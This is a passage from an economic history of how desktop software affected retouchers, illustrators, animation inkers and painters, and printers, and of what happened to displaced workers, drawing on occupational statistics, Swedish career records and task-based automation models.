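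Household figures are much higher. Data USA's *Photographic process workers & processing machine operators* reports 29,086 workers in 2024, with average pay of $85,430. That is about five times the number of workers employers reported in 2023, and about twice the pay. Freelance retouchers could explain some of the difference, but probably not all of it. ASU's *Photographic Process Workers and Processing Machine Operators*, a university careers page, gives only 6,720 jobs for 2025, and official projections of that kind normally include the self-employed.

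Dot etchers and scanner operators belonged to prepress, but the steep fall in prepress jobs doesn't show how many colour specialists lost theirs.

### Who retouches now

In the 1970s, a designer who wanted a telephone wire removed from a photograph of a building sent a print to a specialist, who painted sky over the wire with an airbrush. Green says in *The Adams Retouching Machine, Charlie White III, and life before Photoshop* that he now does this himself in Photoshop.

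Photographers took on more of the editing. They held about 145,000 jobs in 2025, and two thirds of them were self-employed. Most do their own editing, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Photographers*. Printers lost some of their most profitable work as customers did more themselves. CreativePro reports that productivity in printing was higher than in other manufacturing until about 1990 and lower afterwards, and links the change to better versions of Photoshop and Illustrator. The timing fits that explanation, but printers' customers also got other software in the same years.

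As with typesetting, small corrections were hardly worth sending to a specialist, but long jobs were. A designer who can remove a wire in 15 minutes has little reason to explain the job to someone else. A perfume advertisement that takes a retoucher five hours might take the designer 15 hours, and the result might still look wrong.

Dangin's customers had even more reason to delegate. Collins described them as successful photographers who were uncomfortable with the software or uninterested in it, and who trusted him enough to give only vague instructions. Explaining a job to him therefore took very little time. In her profile, quoted in the blog post *Approaching the uncanny valley from the other direction*, she reported that he worked on 144 images in a single issue of *Vogue*, 107 of them advertisements. Baker's *Pascal Dangin on His Pursuit of Excellence* reports that his company had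 about 60 employees, who also handled design and production. If one firm of that size could retouch so much of a leading magazine, the top of the market can't have needed many retouchers.

Retailers also outsource the editing of product photographs for catalogues and online shops. Cutting a shoe out of its background takes little judgement, and one set of instructions can cover thousands of shoes. Once photographs were digital, retailers could send them to firms in countries with lower wages, such as India and Bangladesh. Retouching jobs could therefore fall in the United States while rising worldwide, and American job counts don't include the workers abroad.

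### Did retouching grow while retouchers declined?

There is good evidence that the occupation shrank for people who retouched by hand. It is unproven that it shrank for digital specialists, although retouching is commonly said to have grown as an activity while declining as an occupation. This is hard to establish partly because retouchers tend to work "semi-clandestinely", as Collins puts it in a passage quoted by viz.'s *Photo Retouching Guru*, since their clients would rather not admit to using them.

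The first half is almost certainly true of the number of pictures. In about 2010, the presenter who interviewed Collins said that virtually every professional picture had been digitally retouched. That was his impression, but once a program let people retouch a picture in minutes, they must have retouched many that they would previously have left alone.

The total hours spent retouching are harder to judge. If photographers spend 5 per cent of their time on it, their 145,000 jobs contain the equivalent of 7,250 retouching jobs, more than the 6,720 jobs in the whole photo-processing occupation. The handbook counted 28,000 process workers in 2002. Even if all of them had retouched all day, photographers would match their hours by spending 19 per cent of their time on it. That seems possible, especially since designers retouch as well. But many photographers work part-time, some were already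 retouching their own pictures in 2002, and the 28,000 figure excludes the colour correctors in prepress. Total hours could also have fallen while the number of pictures rose, if the time spent on each picture fell faster.

Researchers could count the specialists by searching the job descriptions that people gave in past censuses for "retoucher", whatever category the clerks put them in. Diaries in which photographers and designers recorded their hours by task would show how much retouching they do themselves. The best source for changes over time would be a large catalogue company's invoices from about 1985 to 2010, listing the number of pictures retouched, the price of each, and the country where the work was done.

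## Illustration: did original work protect the people who made it?

Drawing software couldn't decide what a picture should show, so illustrators kept that part of their job. But it gave them little protection against cheap pictures that other artists had already drawn. Payroll employment in the official category that includes illustrators was slightly higher in 2022 than in 2002, but most artists work for themselves and so aren't counted, and illustrators' fees had stagnated long before then.

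### Conception, style and execution

Conception means deciding what the picture shows. Style is the way an artist draws, which often lets an editor recognise the work without a signature. Execution is making the finished image, in paint, ink or pixels.

In *Is Illustration a Big Enough Profession?*, Steven Heller, art director of the *New York Times Book Review* for almost thirty years, gives an example of conception. An illustrator given an article about America's dependence on foreign oil might draw Uncle Sam receiving a drug fix from OPEC. Heller writes that Brad Holland refused to draw anything so predictable and showed a man pouring a dinosaur out of an oil barrel. The idea would have been the same whether Holland drew it on paper or on a screen.

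Between 1987 and 2022, software mainly changed how illustrators made their pictures. As a student in 1994, Andy Potts made collages with iron-on transfers, scissors and glue. He told Webster, in *Drawing on new ideas*, that Photoshop's layers and unlimited editing then made the process much quicker. Nancy Stahl painted flat shapes in gouache, an opaque watercolour, and found that a vector program, which stores each shape as an outline, gave her the same effect with more control. The Norman Rockwell Museum's *The Decade 1990-2000* adds that artists like her spent hundreds of hours mastering the new tools, so at first the software increased what an illustrator had to know.

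Style changed less. An artist with a distinctive way of drawing could usually keep it on a computer, although Photoshop's transparent layers encouraged montage and some clients complained that early digital pictures looked formulaic. The current O*NET OnLine task list includes software alongside materials such as ink, charcoal and oil paint, and lists composing the picture and conferring with clients as separate tasks.

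### Why clients still needed an artist

A secretary using PageMaker had well-drawn letters that the program spaced automatically, so even a first attempt was readable. Adobe Illustrator started with a blank page, and although it could draw a smooth curve between two points, the user had to know where the curves belonged on a horse's leg.

In the earlier typesetting example, a designer took three times as long as a typesetter to make a correction, but still saved time by doing it alone. But most people who commission a picture of a horse couldn't draw a convincing one however long they spent.

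Simpler images were easier to make without an illustrator. Design Observer (2006) partly attributed illustration's fading status to software that let graphic designers produce their own imagery. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artists and Related Workers*, from the late 2000s, projected fewer opportunities for illustrators because graphics packages and stock art websites helped writers, publishers and art directors create their own illustrations.

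### Ink and paint

Film animation shows what happened to people whose drawing work was only execution. In a traditional cartoon, animators drew each pose on paper. Inkers traced the drawings onto clear plastic sheets called cels, and painters coloured the backs, following a chart. Film runs at 24 frames a second, and animators often made one drawing for every two frames, so a moving character needed about 720 cels per minute on screen.

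Around 1960 Disney began photocopying the animators' drawings straight onto cels, which removed most of the tracing. Its computer system CAPS, developed with Pixar, later replaced the cels, and workers scanned the drawings and coloured them on a screen. *The Rescuers Down Under* (1990) was the first feature Disney made entirely with CAPS. To fill a coat with blue, such a program starts at one point and recolours neighbouring points until it reaches a line. That rule is easy to write down, so painting a cel was a routine task even though doing it neatly took practice. Somebody still had to choose the shade of blue, but only once for thousands of frames.

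The national job counts did not list inkers and painters separately, so the size of the loss is uncertain. Television studios were also sending much of this work to Asia, where wages were lower.

Animators kept drawing by hand for longer, but computers eventually replaced much of that work too. In a computer-generated film, the animator poses a three-dimensional model and the computer produces every frame from it. Many animators no longer needed to draw, though they still had to judge how a body moves.

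### Pictures that already existed

Printers had used ready-made pictures for about two centuries. According to Heller's *Clip Art Never Dies* (2011), print shops around 1800 bought engravings such as the familiar pointing finger from type foundries. In the 1930s the young Paul Rand, later a famous designer, drew for a supplier of stock illustrations. The modern trade in stock photographs took shape in the 1970s, according to Eye (1994).

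Computers made these pictures much easier to find, deliver and reuse. In the 1990s companies sold royalty-free collections on CD, which let a buyer pay once and use the pictures repeatedly. Online libraries then let a designer search for a subject and download a picture the same day.

Royalty-free sales also broke with the usual practice of pricing pictures by use. AIGA's *Use of illustrations* (2024), a guide from the American designers' association, advises basing the fee for a new or stock picture on how the client uses it and how exclusive that use is. Stock photographers charged by use in 1989, according to Pickerell's *Stock Photography's Historic Earnings Decline For Creators* (2020), which describes a long fall in their earnings since. Photography is only a parallel, but illustrators had been selling reuse rights in a similar way.

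Desktop publishing indirectly increased demand for stock pictures. Designers had taken over typesetting, scanning and retouching from other workers, which left them less time to develop ideas and commission artists. Many found it faster to buy a stock picture, according to the Norman Rockwell Museum, and illustrators lost commissions partly as a result.

A simple calculation shows why this put pressure on fees. Suppose a commission costs a fee F and takes h hours of the designer's time for briefing and reviewing sketches. A stock picture costs P and takes s hours to find, and the designer's time costs w an hour. The commission makes sense only if the client values the new picture above the nearest stock picture by at least

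(F − P) + w × (h − s)

In an invented case, a commissioned picture costs $800 and takes 4 hours of a designer's time, a stock picture costs $200 and takes 2 hours, and the designer's time costs $40 an hour. The commissioned picture must be worth at least $680 more to the client than the stock picture. If an online library cuts the stock price to $20 and the search to half an hour, the gap rises to $920. The illustrator's work is as good as before, but the fee has to fall by $240 for the commission to remain as attractive.

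People in the trade disagreed about what buyers lost by choosing stock over commissioned work. Illustrators like to say that a good illustration is half concept and half execution. Richard Askew of StockArt.com argued in 1998 that stock was worth at least as much as commissioned work because clients could "avoid the hassles of sketches and concepts". The illustrator Gibbs replied in *Penny for Your Thoughts*, written around 2000, that those sketches were where the ideas came from. He complained that designers using stock settled for a picture that was close enough. Both men had a financial interest in the argument, Askew through StockArt.com and Gibbs through his commissions and a stock site for his own work.

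Gibbs also argued that stock houses had found no new customers and had only replaced illustrators' fees with smaller ones. He favoured sites where illustrators sold their own stock and kept 90 to 100 per cent of the fee. His claim about customers is probably too strong, because a small charity that could never afford a commission might buy a $20 picture. Nobody seems to have measured how many stock buyers would otherwise have hired an artist.

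### Fees and incomes

Illustration fees had stopped rising well before drawing software existed. In the 1950s the illustrator Al Parker could earn $2,500 for a magazine page or spread. James Hill, a Canadian who had competed for the same work, reckoned that fees should at least have doubled over fifteen years, but they hadn't risen, according to a March 1978 article in *Creativity* magazine, quoted by Today's Inspiration (2011).

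Illustrators worked at 1980s rates throughout the 1990s, according to the Norman Rockwell Museum. American consumer prices rose by about a third in that decade, so an unchanged fee bought about a quarter less by the end. The museum also mentions that a recession in the early 1990s made clients cautious about nonessential services.

Separately, changes in magazines hurt illustrators. The Christian Science Monitor's *Illustrators Risk the Stigma Of `Second-Class' Artists* describes how self-help articles and advertisements replaced the stories that had once filled popular magazines and needed pictures. Heller says illustration still had prominent space from the mid-1960s into the 1990s, but most commissions later shrank to "spots", small pictures that fill a gap in the text. Photographers got the big spaces. As an art director, Heller looked at three portfolios a day, four days a week, and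 concluded that too many artists were chasing too few jobs.

American printing grew until 1998, so the general decline of print can't explain why fees were flat earlier in the 1990s. Editors' preference for photographs could partly explain the flat fees. After 2000, print shrank while online stock libraries grew, and the available figures don't separate the effects of these two changes.

Income surveys from Britain show how little many illustrators earned by the late 2010s:

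- For 2017, 69 per cent of more than 1,200 illustrators felt that they couldn't live comfortably from illustration alone, according to Design Week's *69% of illustrators do not earn enough to live comfortably* (2018).
- In 2018, 41 per cent earned less than £9,999 before tax, according to It's Nice That.
- In the 2019/20 survey, 60 per cent of full-time illustrators earned no more than £20,000 a year. Over half of illustrators worked mainly on commissions under £500, and another quarter on projects under £1,000, according to Design Week's *Illustrators’ Survey 2019/2020 reveals continued financial struggle of profession*.

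These surveys relied on volunteers, and the 2017 one recruited them through social media, so struggling illustrators may have been more likely to reply. They also can't show a decline, because they have no comparable figures from before stock libraries.

CREATe, a copyright research centre in Glasgow, surveyed 1,451 British visual artists for its *New Report* (2024). The typical professional earned £12,500 from self-employment in 2023, 47.5 per cent less in real terms than in 2010. Earnings fell for illustrators, photographers and fine artists alike, so stock illustration is unlikely to be the main cause, since it doesn't compete with gallery paintings. The researchers point to the pandemic and Brexit, and 2023 was also the first full year in which clients could easily use AI image generators. According to The Daily Cartoonist's *State of Illustration 2025* (2025), median earnings were rising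 by 2025 for full-time illustrators in Britain and the United States, but more illustrators were taking outside work.

### Jobs up to 2022

The 1990 American census counted 212,762 painters, sculptors, craft artists and printmakers, 145 per cent more than in 1970. The category covered more than 50 occupations, according to Ellis and Beresford. Nearly all of the growth came before drawing software was common.

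The picture looks different in the late 1990s. The National Endowment for the Arts' *Artist Employment in 2000* (2001), which uses the household survey, reports that the number of designers rose by 80,000, or 12 per cent, between 1997 and 2000, while the number of painters, sculptors and craft artists fell by 13,000, or 5 per cent, to 238,000. These figures alone don't show that designers with computers were replacing artists.

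The evidence for that is thin. The number of artists was slightly higher in 1999 than in 1997, so the whole net fall came in one year. The sample is so small that 13,000 people represent only six or seven respondents a month. A catch-all category for artists without another title grew by 20,000 over the same period, so a few answers coded differently could account for the loss. Both categories were also very broad, and the main count leaves out 31,000 people who worked as painters, sculptors or craft artists in a second job in 2000.

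The classification break then grouped illustrators with painters and sculptors. Even before that, in 1987, many people in what is now called graphic design called themselves illustrators, according to WhatTheyThink, so some of the apparent movement between the two occupations may be people changing their job title.

The payroll figures below come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *2002 National Occupational Employment and Wage Estimates* (2002), *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2005*, 2011 data, and *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2022* (2022). They leave out the self-employed.

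| Occupation | Year | Payroll jobs | Median hourly pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine artists, including illustrators | 2002 | 10,280 | $16.95 |
| Fine artists, including illustrators | 2005 | 10,390 | $19.85 |
| Fine artists, including illustrators | 2011 | 11,830 | $21.44 |
| Fine artists, including illustrators | 2022 | 12,080 | $27.67 |
| Animators and special-effects artists | 2002 | 34,150 | $21.14 |
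| Animators and special-effects artists | 2022 | 35,990 | $47.57 |

Payroll jobs for fine artists rose by 18 per cent over twenty years, but because of sampling error, the true number in 2022 could have been from about 8,900 to 15,300. Median pay rose by 63 per cent, about the same as consumer prices.

Few of these workers were illustrators in the usual sense. Newspaper, magazine and book publishers employed 250 of them in 2022. Personal care businesses employed 880, many of them presumably tattoo artists. The job titles that workers report also include ice carver and blacksmith.

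Most fine artists are missing from the table. The Bureau of Labor Statistics estimated that there were 30,000 fine artist jobs in 2006, including the self-employed, roughly three times the payroll figure for 2005. It had no earnings data for the self-employed. For 2010, its *Craft and Fine Artists* combined two or more of the earlier categories and gave 56,900 jobs. The equivalent for 2006 is 38,800, or 52,800 if the new total also included artists with no other title, so the number of jobs grew by about 47% or 8% in four years, depending on which artists were counted.

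Animators' numbers are just as unstable. Employers reported 20,430 of them in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2021* (2021), and 76 per cent more a year later. The occupation would count as having shrunk if measured from 2002 to 2021, when it lost 40 per cent of its payroll jobs, but as having held if measured from 2002 to 2022, when it gained 5 per cent.

Figures that include the self-employed support the gloomier answer. Animators held 87,000 jobs in 2006 and 57,100 in 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Special Effects Artists and Animators*. In 2024, 62 per cent were self-employed, which leaves about 21,700 on payrolls, close to the 2021 figure. The 2022 estimate may have been too high, though employers could also have cut jobs afterwards.

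### What originality protected

Illustrators may have survived because their central task wasn't routine. Nobody could write rules for turning an article about oil into a picture of a dinosaur, so no conventional program could do it for an art director. What happened to the inkers and painters supports this explanation. They also did skilled work on drawings, but other people had already decided what to draw and how it should look.

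But a buyer who finds a suitable stock picture doesn't need anyone to invent a new one. Whether a task is routine helps predict whether a program can do it, but clients may stop paying for a task even if no program can do it.

Illustrators may have kept their job title while their pay and security fell. The evidence that pay fell is fairly good for the 1990s, when flat fees lost value to inflation. The evidence that security fell is weaker, since many illustrators had always been freelancers. Low fees may also reflect how many people want to draw for a living. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expected more qualified artists than openings even while it forecast growth.

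Digitisation also opened other markets. Websites needed artwork, and illustrators could sell prints and originals directly to the public. According to a more recent account from the Norman Rockwell Museum, illustrators have never had greater opportunity. Pay can still fall as opportunities grow, because buyers can also compare more artists online.

The need for new ideas probably kept illustration alive, while stock pictures were one of several reasons it paid poorly. Illustrators were safest when no existing picture would do. A surgeon with a new procedure can't find a drawing of it in a stock library, and in the late 2000s official forecasters expected demand for medical illustrators, a small group, to grow. But an editor who needed a picture of a handshake to run beside a business column could buy one drawn years before.

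## Did the displaced workers get the new jobs?

Some displaced workers got the new jobs, but growth in a neighbouring occupation doesn't show how many. Swedish records that follow individuals suggest that most people in shrinking occupations lost only a little income over a career, while the lowest-paid lost much more. The evidence on printers is more limited, and much of it comes from people who kept their jobs.

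Between 1987 and about 2008, American prepress trade shops lost 45,000 workers. Even if all of them had moved into graphic design, they would have filled only 42 per cent of the 107,000 jobs it added.

Most displaced workers probably did not get the new jobs. A typesetting firm could close in one city while design studios were hiring in another. Designers typically needed a bachelor's degree, and a fifty-year-old compositor who had trained as an apprentice was unlikely to spend four years getting one. Most of the additional designers were freelancers, who had to find their own clients. At New York's newspapers, many of the new jobs were seen as women's work, so a male printer might not have applied or been hired.

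### Swedish careers from 1985 to 2013

*Individual Consequences of Occupational Decline* (Edin, Evans and colleagues, 2022) used Swedish government records to follow people who held a job in November 1985, whatever they did afterwards. The main sample contains 877,324 people who were aged 25 to 36 in 1985, so they were still under 65 when the records ended in 2013.

The researchers compared the 1986–87 and 2018–19 editions of the American careers handbook and matched its job titles to Swedish ones. They counted a Swedish occupation as declining if its American equivalent lost more than a quarter of its jobs between 1984 and 2016. They preferred American figures partly because Sweden's later job categories, like the American ones after 2000, were too broad to show small trades that had already shrunk. By this measure, 13 per cent of Swedish employees in 1985 worked in an occupation that later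 declined.

The study names drafters, typists and telephone operators among the American occupations that declined sharply. None of its examples is a printing trade. Swedish compositors may well be in the data, since the matching covered 91 per cent of workers, but the main estimates pool all the declining occupations. The study also starts too late to cover typesetters who lost their jobs to the computers of the 1970s.

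At the outset, about 27 per cent of workers in declining occupations were women, compared with 52 per cent in other occupations, and 46 per cent had only compulsory schooling, compared with 33 per cent. A simple comparison of later earnings would therefore mix the effect of the decline with the effects of sex and education. Edin and colleagues instead compared workers in declining occupations with other workers of the same sex, age, schooling, county and 1985 earnings. As a check, they looked at men's test scores from military service. Men in declining occupations had scored lower, but most of the gap disappeared once the researchers accounted for these characteristics.

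Ambitious people may also avoid occupations that are expected to shrink. The 1986–87 handbook gave each occupation one of five outlooks, from "declining" to "increasing faster than average". The researchers held this outlook constant, along with each occupation's size and past growth in Sweden, which brought them closer to isolating unexpected declines.

People in declining occupations earned about 5 per cent less between 1986 and 2013 than similar people in other occupations. When the researchers also accounted for the forecasts and compared people in similar occupations and industries, the loss was about 2 per cent. By another measure, people lost between one and just over two years of starting pay over the 28 years. Losses were larger during the recessions of the 1990s and late 2000s.

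The loss varied widely with workers' pay within each occupation. The lowest-paid third lost 8 to 11 per cent of their earnings and between 1.2 and 1.4 years of employment, and spent about 63 more days unemployed than similar workers elsewhere. The best-paid third lost little or nothing.

A simple model of job choice predicts the opposite pattern. Suppose that demand for typists falls and some of them become cashiers. The best typists should lose most, because they give up work at which they excelled, while the worst have little to lose by switching. Edin and colleagues suggest that the difficulty of finding and learning a new job explains the difference. If able people find new work faster, the best typists can move to other jobs while the worst either stay in a shrinking trade or spend a long time looking for work.

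### What a small average loss can hide

The Swedish estimates compare workers in declining occupations with other workers. If new technology raised the other workers' earnings, part of the 2 to 5 per cent gap is gains that workers in declining occupations missed, and their absolute loss was smaller. The estimates could also understate the loss, because people who leave a shrinking occupation may crowd into similar ones and hold down pay there. Excluding groups that mixed declining and stable occupations raised the estimated loss to between 3 and 6 per cent.

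More seriously for the question about typesetters and designers, a small loss of earnings doesn't mean that people got the new jobs in their own field. A drafter who became a bus driver on the same pay would show no loss. In the study, 29 per cent of the sample were in the same occupation in 2013 as in 1985, and people who started in declining occupations were 11 percentage points less likely to have stayed than similar people in other occupations. But there was no sign that those who stayed in a declining occupation did significantly worse than those who left.

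The declines were also fairly mild. Employment in the declining Swedish occupations fell by about 18 per cent on average between 1985 and 2013, far less than in American typesetting, although the broad categories probably hide part of the fall. Edin and colleagues separately examined occupations whose American equivalents had lost more than half their jobs, and found earnings losses of roughly 1 to 4 per cent, no larger than in the main results. That is reassuring, but the comparison group included people in occupations that had shrunk by less than half, which could make the losses look smaller.

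### American evidence on job loss

Sweden has strong unions and spends heavily on helping people find work, so American workers might have fared worse. In an earlier version of the study, Edin, Evans and colleagues (2019) repeated the analysis with the National Longitudinal Survey of Youth, which follows the same group of Americans over many years. Their estimates of the average earnings loss were close to zero. The sample was about a hundredth the size of the Swedish one, but large enough to rule out a loss of 7 per cent or more. Its members were young in the late 1980s, though, so it can't show what happened to printers who were already fifty.

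Losses are much larger for people who lose a job suddenly. Edin and colleagues cite studies of mass layoffs that found losses of 4 to 6 per cent of annual earnings in Sweden five to ten years later, and 7 to 14 per cent in the United States. Aaronson and Housinger's *The impact of technology on displacement and reemployment* cites a study of long-serving Pennsylvania workers who lost their jobs in the early 1980s. Six years later, their losses still equalled about 25 per cent of their previous earnings. Like many printers, these workers had spent years learning skills that other employers might not pay for. But Pennsylvania was losing heavy industry at the time, so printers in cities with stronger economies may have done better.

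Aaronson and Housinger, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, studied whether technology made workers more likely to lose their jobs. They used national surveys from the late 1980s and the 1990s, covering about 94,000 workers aged 30 to 59, and looked at people who had lost a job they had held for at least five years. Employers were more likely to abolish individual positions in industries that used more advanced technology. They found less evidence that technology led to plant closures, and none that it displaced older or less skilled workers more often than others.

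Aaronson and Housinger found that workers displaced from industries where more people used computers or worked in research were less likely to find new jobs, and that the less skilled had the most difficulty. They found no such link when they measured technology by productivity or by spending on computers. About 88 per cent of those who had lost their jobs at least two years before the survey had found new ones, although the study didn't examine what those jobs paid.

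The survey is poorly suited to studying the printing trades. Aaronson and Housinger measured technology by industry, so a typesetter and a designer at the same company would get the same score even if computers helped one and replaced the other. The survey also left out people who had resigned, which may have excluded printers who took a payment to leave.

### What printers' unions obtained

Strong unions handled the new machines partly through payments to workers who left. In the best-known American agreement, from 1974, the New York printers' union let the *New York Times* and the *Daily News* automate their composing rooms in return for guaranteed lifetime jobs for the papers' regular printers. The union could demand this because a newspaper can't sell yesterday's edition once a strike is over, and the union's members had helped shut the city's papers for 114 days in 1962 and 1963.

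Such a guarantee protected the printer, but the paper could abolish the position once the printer left, so publishers had a reason to offer buyouts. Suppose a printer earns $20,000 a year, has eight years left before retirement, and has only enough work to fill half the day. Keeping the printer costs the paper about $10,000 a year more than the work is worth, or $80,000 in all. If the printer could earn $12,000 a year elsewhere, leaving would cost $64,000 in lost pay, so any payment between $64,000 and $80,000 would make both sides better off. Without the guarantee, the paper could have dismissed the printer.

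If the printer could earn only $8,000 elsewhere, leaving would cost $96,000, and no buyout would suit both sides. Buyouts therefore tend to attract people with good alternatives, while those who most need the job stay. So the later careers of printers who took them are a poor guide to how the rest would have managed.

Guarantees of lifetime employment also depended on the employer's survival. A large newspaper could afford to keep paying underused printers for years, but a typesetting firm that had lost its customers to desktop publishing could not, however strong its union contract.

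Retraining was similarly uneven. One of the midwestern printers that Theodore Lewis visited filled the new jobs from outside, even though it was a union shop. Retraining inside a firm helped only if the firm still had work for the people it trained.

Researchers advising the industry paid little attention to these questions at the time. Holloway (1983), in *The Role of the Printing Industry of the Future*, described job losses, new jobs, retraining and company closures as consequences of the new technology in Britain. He had worked on reports for Pira, the British printing industry's research association, including a ten-year technology forecast for the industry's training board. By his account, the reports didn't examine the effects on the workforce in any detail and avoided industrial relations completely.

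### Those who stayed and those who came in

Parnell (2006), in *From Gutenberg to Gates*, studied five printing companies in Edinburgh in 1991–92, 1996–97 and 2005–06. Computerised typesetting reduced the skill the work required, but workers still found uses for what they had learned on older equipment, and they liked acquiring computer skills. They complained mainly about time pressure, because customers now dealt with them more directly and expected each job much sooner. Both workers and managers found it harder to meet their own standards of quality. Parnell found mutual respect between managers and skilled workers, which doesn't fit well with the view that employers used the machines to subdue skilled workers.

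Her evidence comes from people still working at those firms. She returned to the same companies but not to the same individuals, so the study can't show where the people who left went. Those people might also have described the change less favorably.

Parnell's own career shows how the workforce could change without anyone retraining. In the 1980s a printing firm that was introducing computerised equipment hired her as a compositor, though she had served no apprenticeship. Because the new machines had keyboards, employers could choose from a much larger group, including women, whom apprenticeship had largely kept out. The firm still expected her to join the union immediately. In her case the union kept its membership but lost control over who could enter the trade, which had been a source of its bargaining power.

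She later moved to the printing department of an Edinburgh college and then taught industrial sociology. Neuschatz, another former typesetter, was a shop steward and labour organiser in the early 1970s. He was also an insurgent within the American union, so he had reason to criticise its leaders. Neither is likely to be typical, because typesetters who went on to drive taxis or retired early had less reason to write about the trade.

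James Bessen recalls that many typesetters became desktop publishers, which is plausible, but the new jobs did not last long. A typesetter who retrained at 45 in 1995 would have been 56 in 2006, when most desktop publishing jobs were about to disappear.

### Could retirement and slow hiring absorb the decline?

An occupation can shrink without dismissals if employers stop replacing people who leave. Edin and colleagues think this is probably why the average loss in Sweden was smaller than the losses after mass layoffs. Whether the trades in this history could have shrunk this way depends first on how fast they declined.

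The Swedish data give a rough idea of normal turnover. If 71 per cent of workers leave an occupation over 28 years, about 4 per cent leave each year, even before most of them reach retirement age. Turnover is higher in American drafting, where the official projection is 14,400 openings a year, or 8 per cent of drafters, nearly all to replace people who leave. If employers stopped all hiring in an occupation, it could therefore shrink by 4 to 8 per cent a year without any dismissals.

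Drafting employment shrank by less than 3 per cent a year even after 1999, slowly enough that turnover could account for the whole decline. Prepress employment fell by about 6 per cent a year between 2002 and 2023, which turnover might just have accounted for. Photo-processing employment fell by about 18 per cent a year between 2011 and 2020, far too fast for turnover to explain.

These national rates make the adjustment look easier than it was. People retire a few at a time from every firm, but job losses are concentrated at particular firms. If one typesetting company in twenty closes each year, the trade shrinks by 5 per cent, but everyone at that company loses their job at once. Printers may also have been slower to leave than other workers, because their pay was good and seniority protected them. Some of those who left "voluntarily" must have gone because they expected to be dismissed.

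A strong union could slow the loss of jobs at a firm that stayed open, and a job guarantee could let most of that loss happen through retirement. Unions probably did less for printers' pay in their next jobs, because printers couldn't take the union's bargaining power with them. Edin and colleagues warn that future losses may be larger in skilled occupations whose members have invested heavily in specialised training or earn more than they could elsewhere. Both were true of compositors, so the Swedish average may understate what they lost.

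The evidence on whether public support helps is mixed. Some evidence suggests that Sweden's retraining programmes raise earnings, but Aaronson and Housinger report that American research found little return on government training relative to its cost. Swedish agreements between unions and employers also provided counselling for laid-off workers, but a careful evaluation found no strong evidence that it helped. American workers in declining occupations didn't clearly lose more on average than Swedish ones, despite getting less help. Losses in the two countries differ more after mass layoffs, when people have no time to plan a move, so public support may matter most when an occupation declines quickly.

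Slow hiring also shifts some of the harm to people who never enter the trade. The main Swedish sample starts at age 25 and includes only people who already had jobs. It therefore doesn't count the losses of a school leaver who would have become an apprentice compositor in 1985 but found that the local printer had stopped taking apprentices.

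## Which features of the work predicted displacement

Among six of the trades in this history, displacement was most likely where the people who ordered the work could use software to do it themselves, as designers did with typesetting and engineers with drawing. The more usual predictor, how routine the work was, does almost as well, with a difference of about one trade in six. It also better explains the losses of the 1970s, when composing rooms shrank even though customers were still sending out their copy to be typeset.

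The two features affect jobs by different routes. Suppose software multiplies each worker's output by A, demand has an elasticity of ε, and the occupation keeps a share s of the work. Extending the earlier demand formula gives

jobs after ÷ jobs before = s × A^(ε − 1)

How routine the work is mainly helps predict A, the amount by which software speeds it up, because conventional programs speed up routine tasks most. The share of the work that stays with the occupation, s, falls when customers do the work themselves. If the elasticity of demand is 1, employment depends only on s. Software could then make the work ten times faster without eliminating any jobs if s didn't change, or make it only slightly faster and eliminate four fifths of the jobs if customers took over four fifths of the work.

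### Routine content

In 2003 the economists David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane argued that computers replace people in routine tasks, whose rules a programmer can write down, and assist them in tasks that need problem-solving or persuasion. Economists call this the routine-task hypothesis.

The claim that automation displaces routine work has held up fairly well at the level of tasks. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, had a language model sort the tasks in American job descriptions into abstract, routine and manual ones. Half of the tasks listed in 1977 were routine. Of the tasks that had disappeared by 2018, two thirds were routine, compared with 17 per cent of the new ones. The pattern is weaker when they weight the tasks by how many people did them. Routine tasks then make up 42 per cent of the 1977 total and 46 per cent of those that disappeared.

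Autor and Thompson found no significant link between the share of an occupation's tasks that were routine in 1977 and its later change in employment. Their estimate is imprecise, and it compares occupations only within broad groups, such as clerical or production work, so it can't capture the decline of a whole group. Still, it suggests that routine content is a poor guide to which of two clerical jobs will shrink.

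Among the creative trades, routine content correctly predicts the displacement of typesetters and of film animation's inkers and painters. It doesn't predict the near disappearance of hand retouching, because nobody could write down rules for deciding which shadow to darken on a face. It also doesn't distinguish desktop publishing specialists from graphic designers. Both laid out pages with the same programs, so that task was about equally routine for both, but the specialists almost disappeared, partly because designers took over their work.

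### Autor and Thompson's model

Autor and Thompson argue that the effect of automation depends on whether it removes a job's hard tasks or its easy ones. In their model, every occupation combines expert tasks with generic ones that anybody can do. The expert tasks range in difficulty from 0 to 1, and workers' expertise is spread evenly over the same range. A worker can do a job only if their expertise at least equals the difficulty of the hardest task that machines don't do.

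Suppose an occupation's hardest task has a difficulty of 0.6, and 40 per cent of workers qualify for the occupation. If machines can do every task up to 0.4, a person must still do the hardest one, so the same 40 per cent qualify. These workers spend more of their time on difficult work and produce more, so their pay rises. Once machines can do tasks up to 0.6, only the generic tasks are left and everyone qualifies. Newcomers enter, employment jumps, and pay falls to the level of any other unskilled job.

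When automation removes an occupation's easy tasks, pay rises, at least relative to other occupations, while employment falls. The reverse happens when it removes the hard tasks.

The model makes two assumptions that matter for the design trades. The first is that the remaining tasks stay with the same occupation, so customers can't take them over. The second is that the elasticity of demand is above 1, which rules out a market where buyers already have all the pages or drawings they want. In a footnote, Autor and Thompson accept that such a market could also explain some of the falls in employment they attribute to rising expertise.

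### Measuring expertise by rare words

To test the model, Autor and Thompson needed a measure of expertise that covered every kind of work, so they used the rarity of the words in each task description. Specialists invent words for things that they often discuss and outsiders rarely discuss, which means a description full of rare words probably describes specialised work. "Luminance", for example, is about a thousand times rarer than "color".

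The measure gives a higher score to rare words that are concentrated in a few subjects. "Pernicious" is rare but appears in novels, law and medicine, so it scores lower than an equally rare word that appears mostly in one subject, as "elasticity" does in economics. A task's score is the average for its words, and an occupation's score is the average for its tasks.

They then compared the job descriptions of 1977 with those of 2018. The wording had almost always changed, so they used a language model to represent each task as a point in a space where similar meanings lie close together. They counted a 1977 task as retained if it had a close enough neighbour in 2018, and as removed if it didn't. They counted a 2018 task with no close neighbour in 1977 as added. File clerks, for instance, lost the task of punching data onto cards and gained the task of entering it into a computer.

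Across 303 occupations between 1980 and 2018, a rise of one standard deviation in expertise was associated with about 18 per cent higher wages, but a rise of a tenth of a standard deviation was associated with about 5 per cent lower employment over a decade. The number of tasks had a separate effect, and an occupation with 10 per cent more tasks had about 14 per cent more employment.

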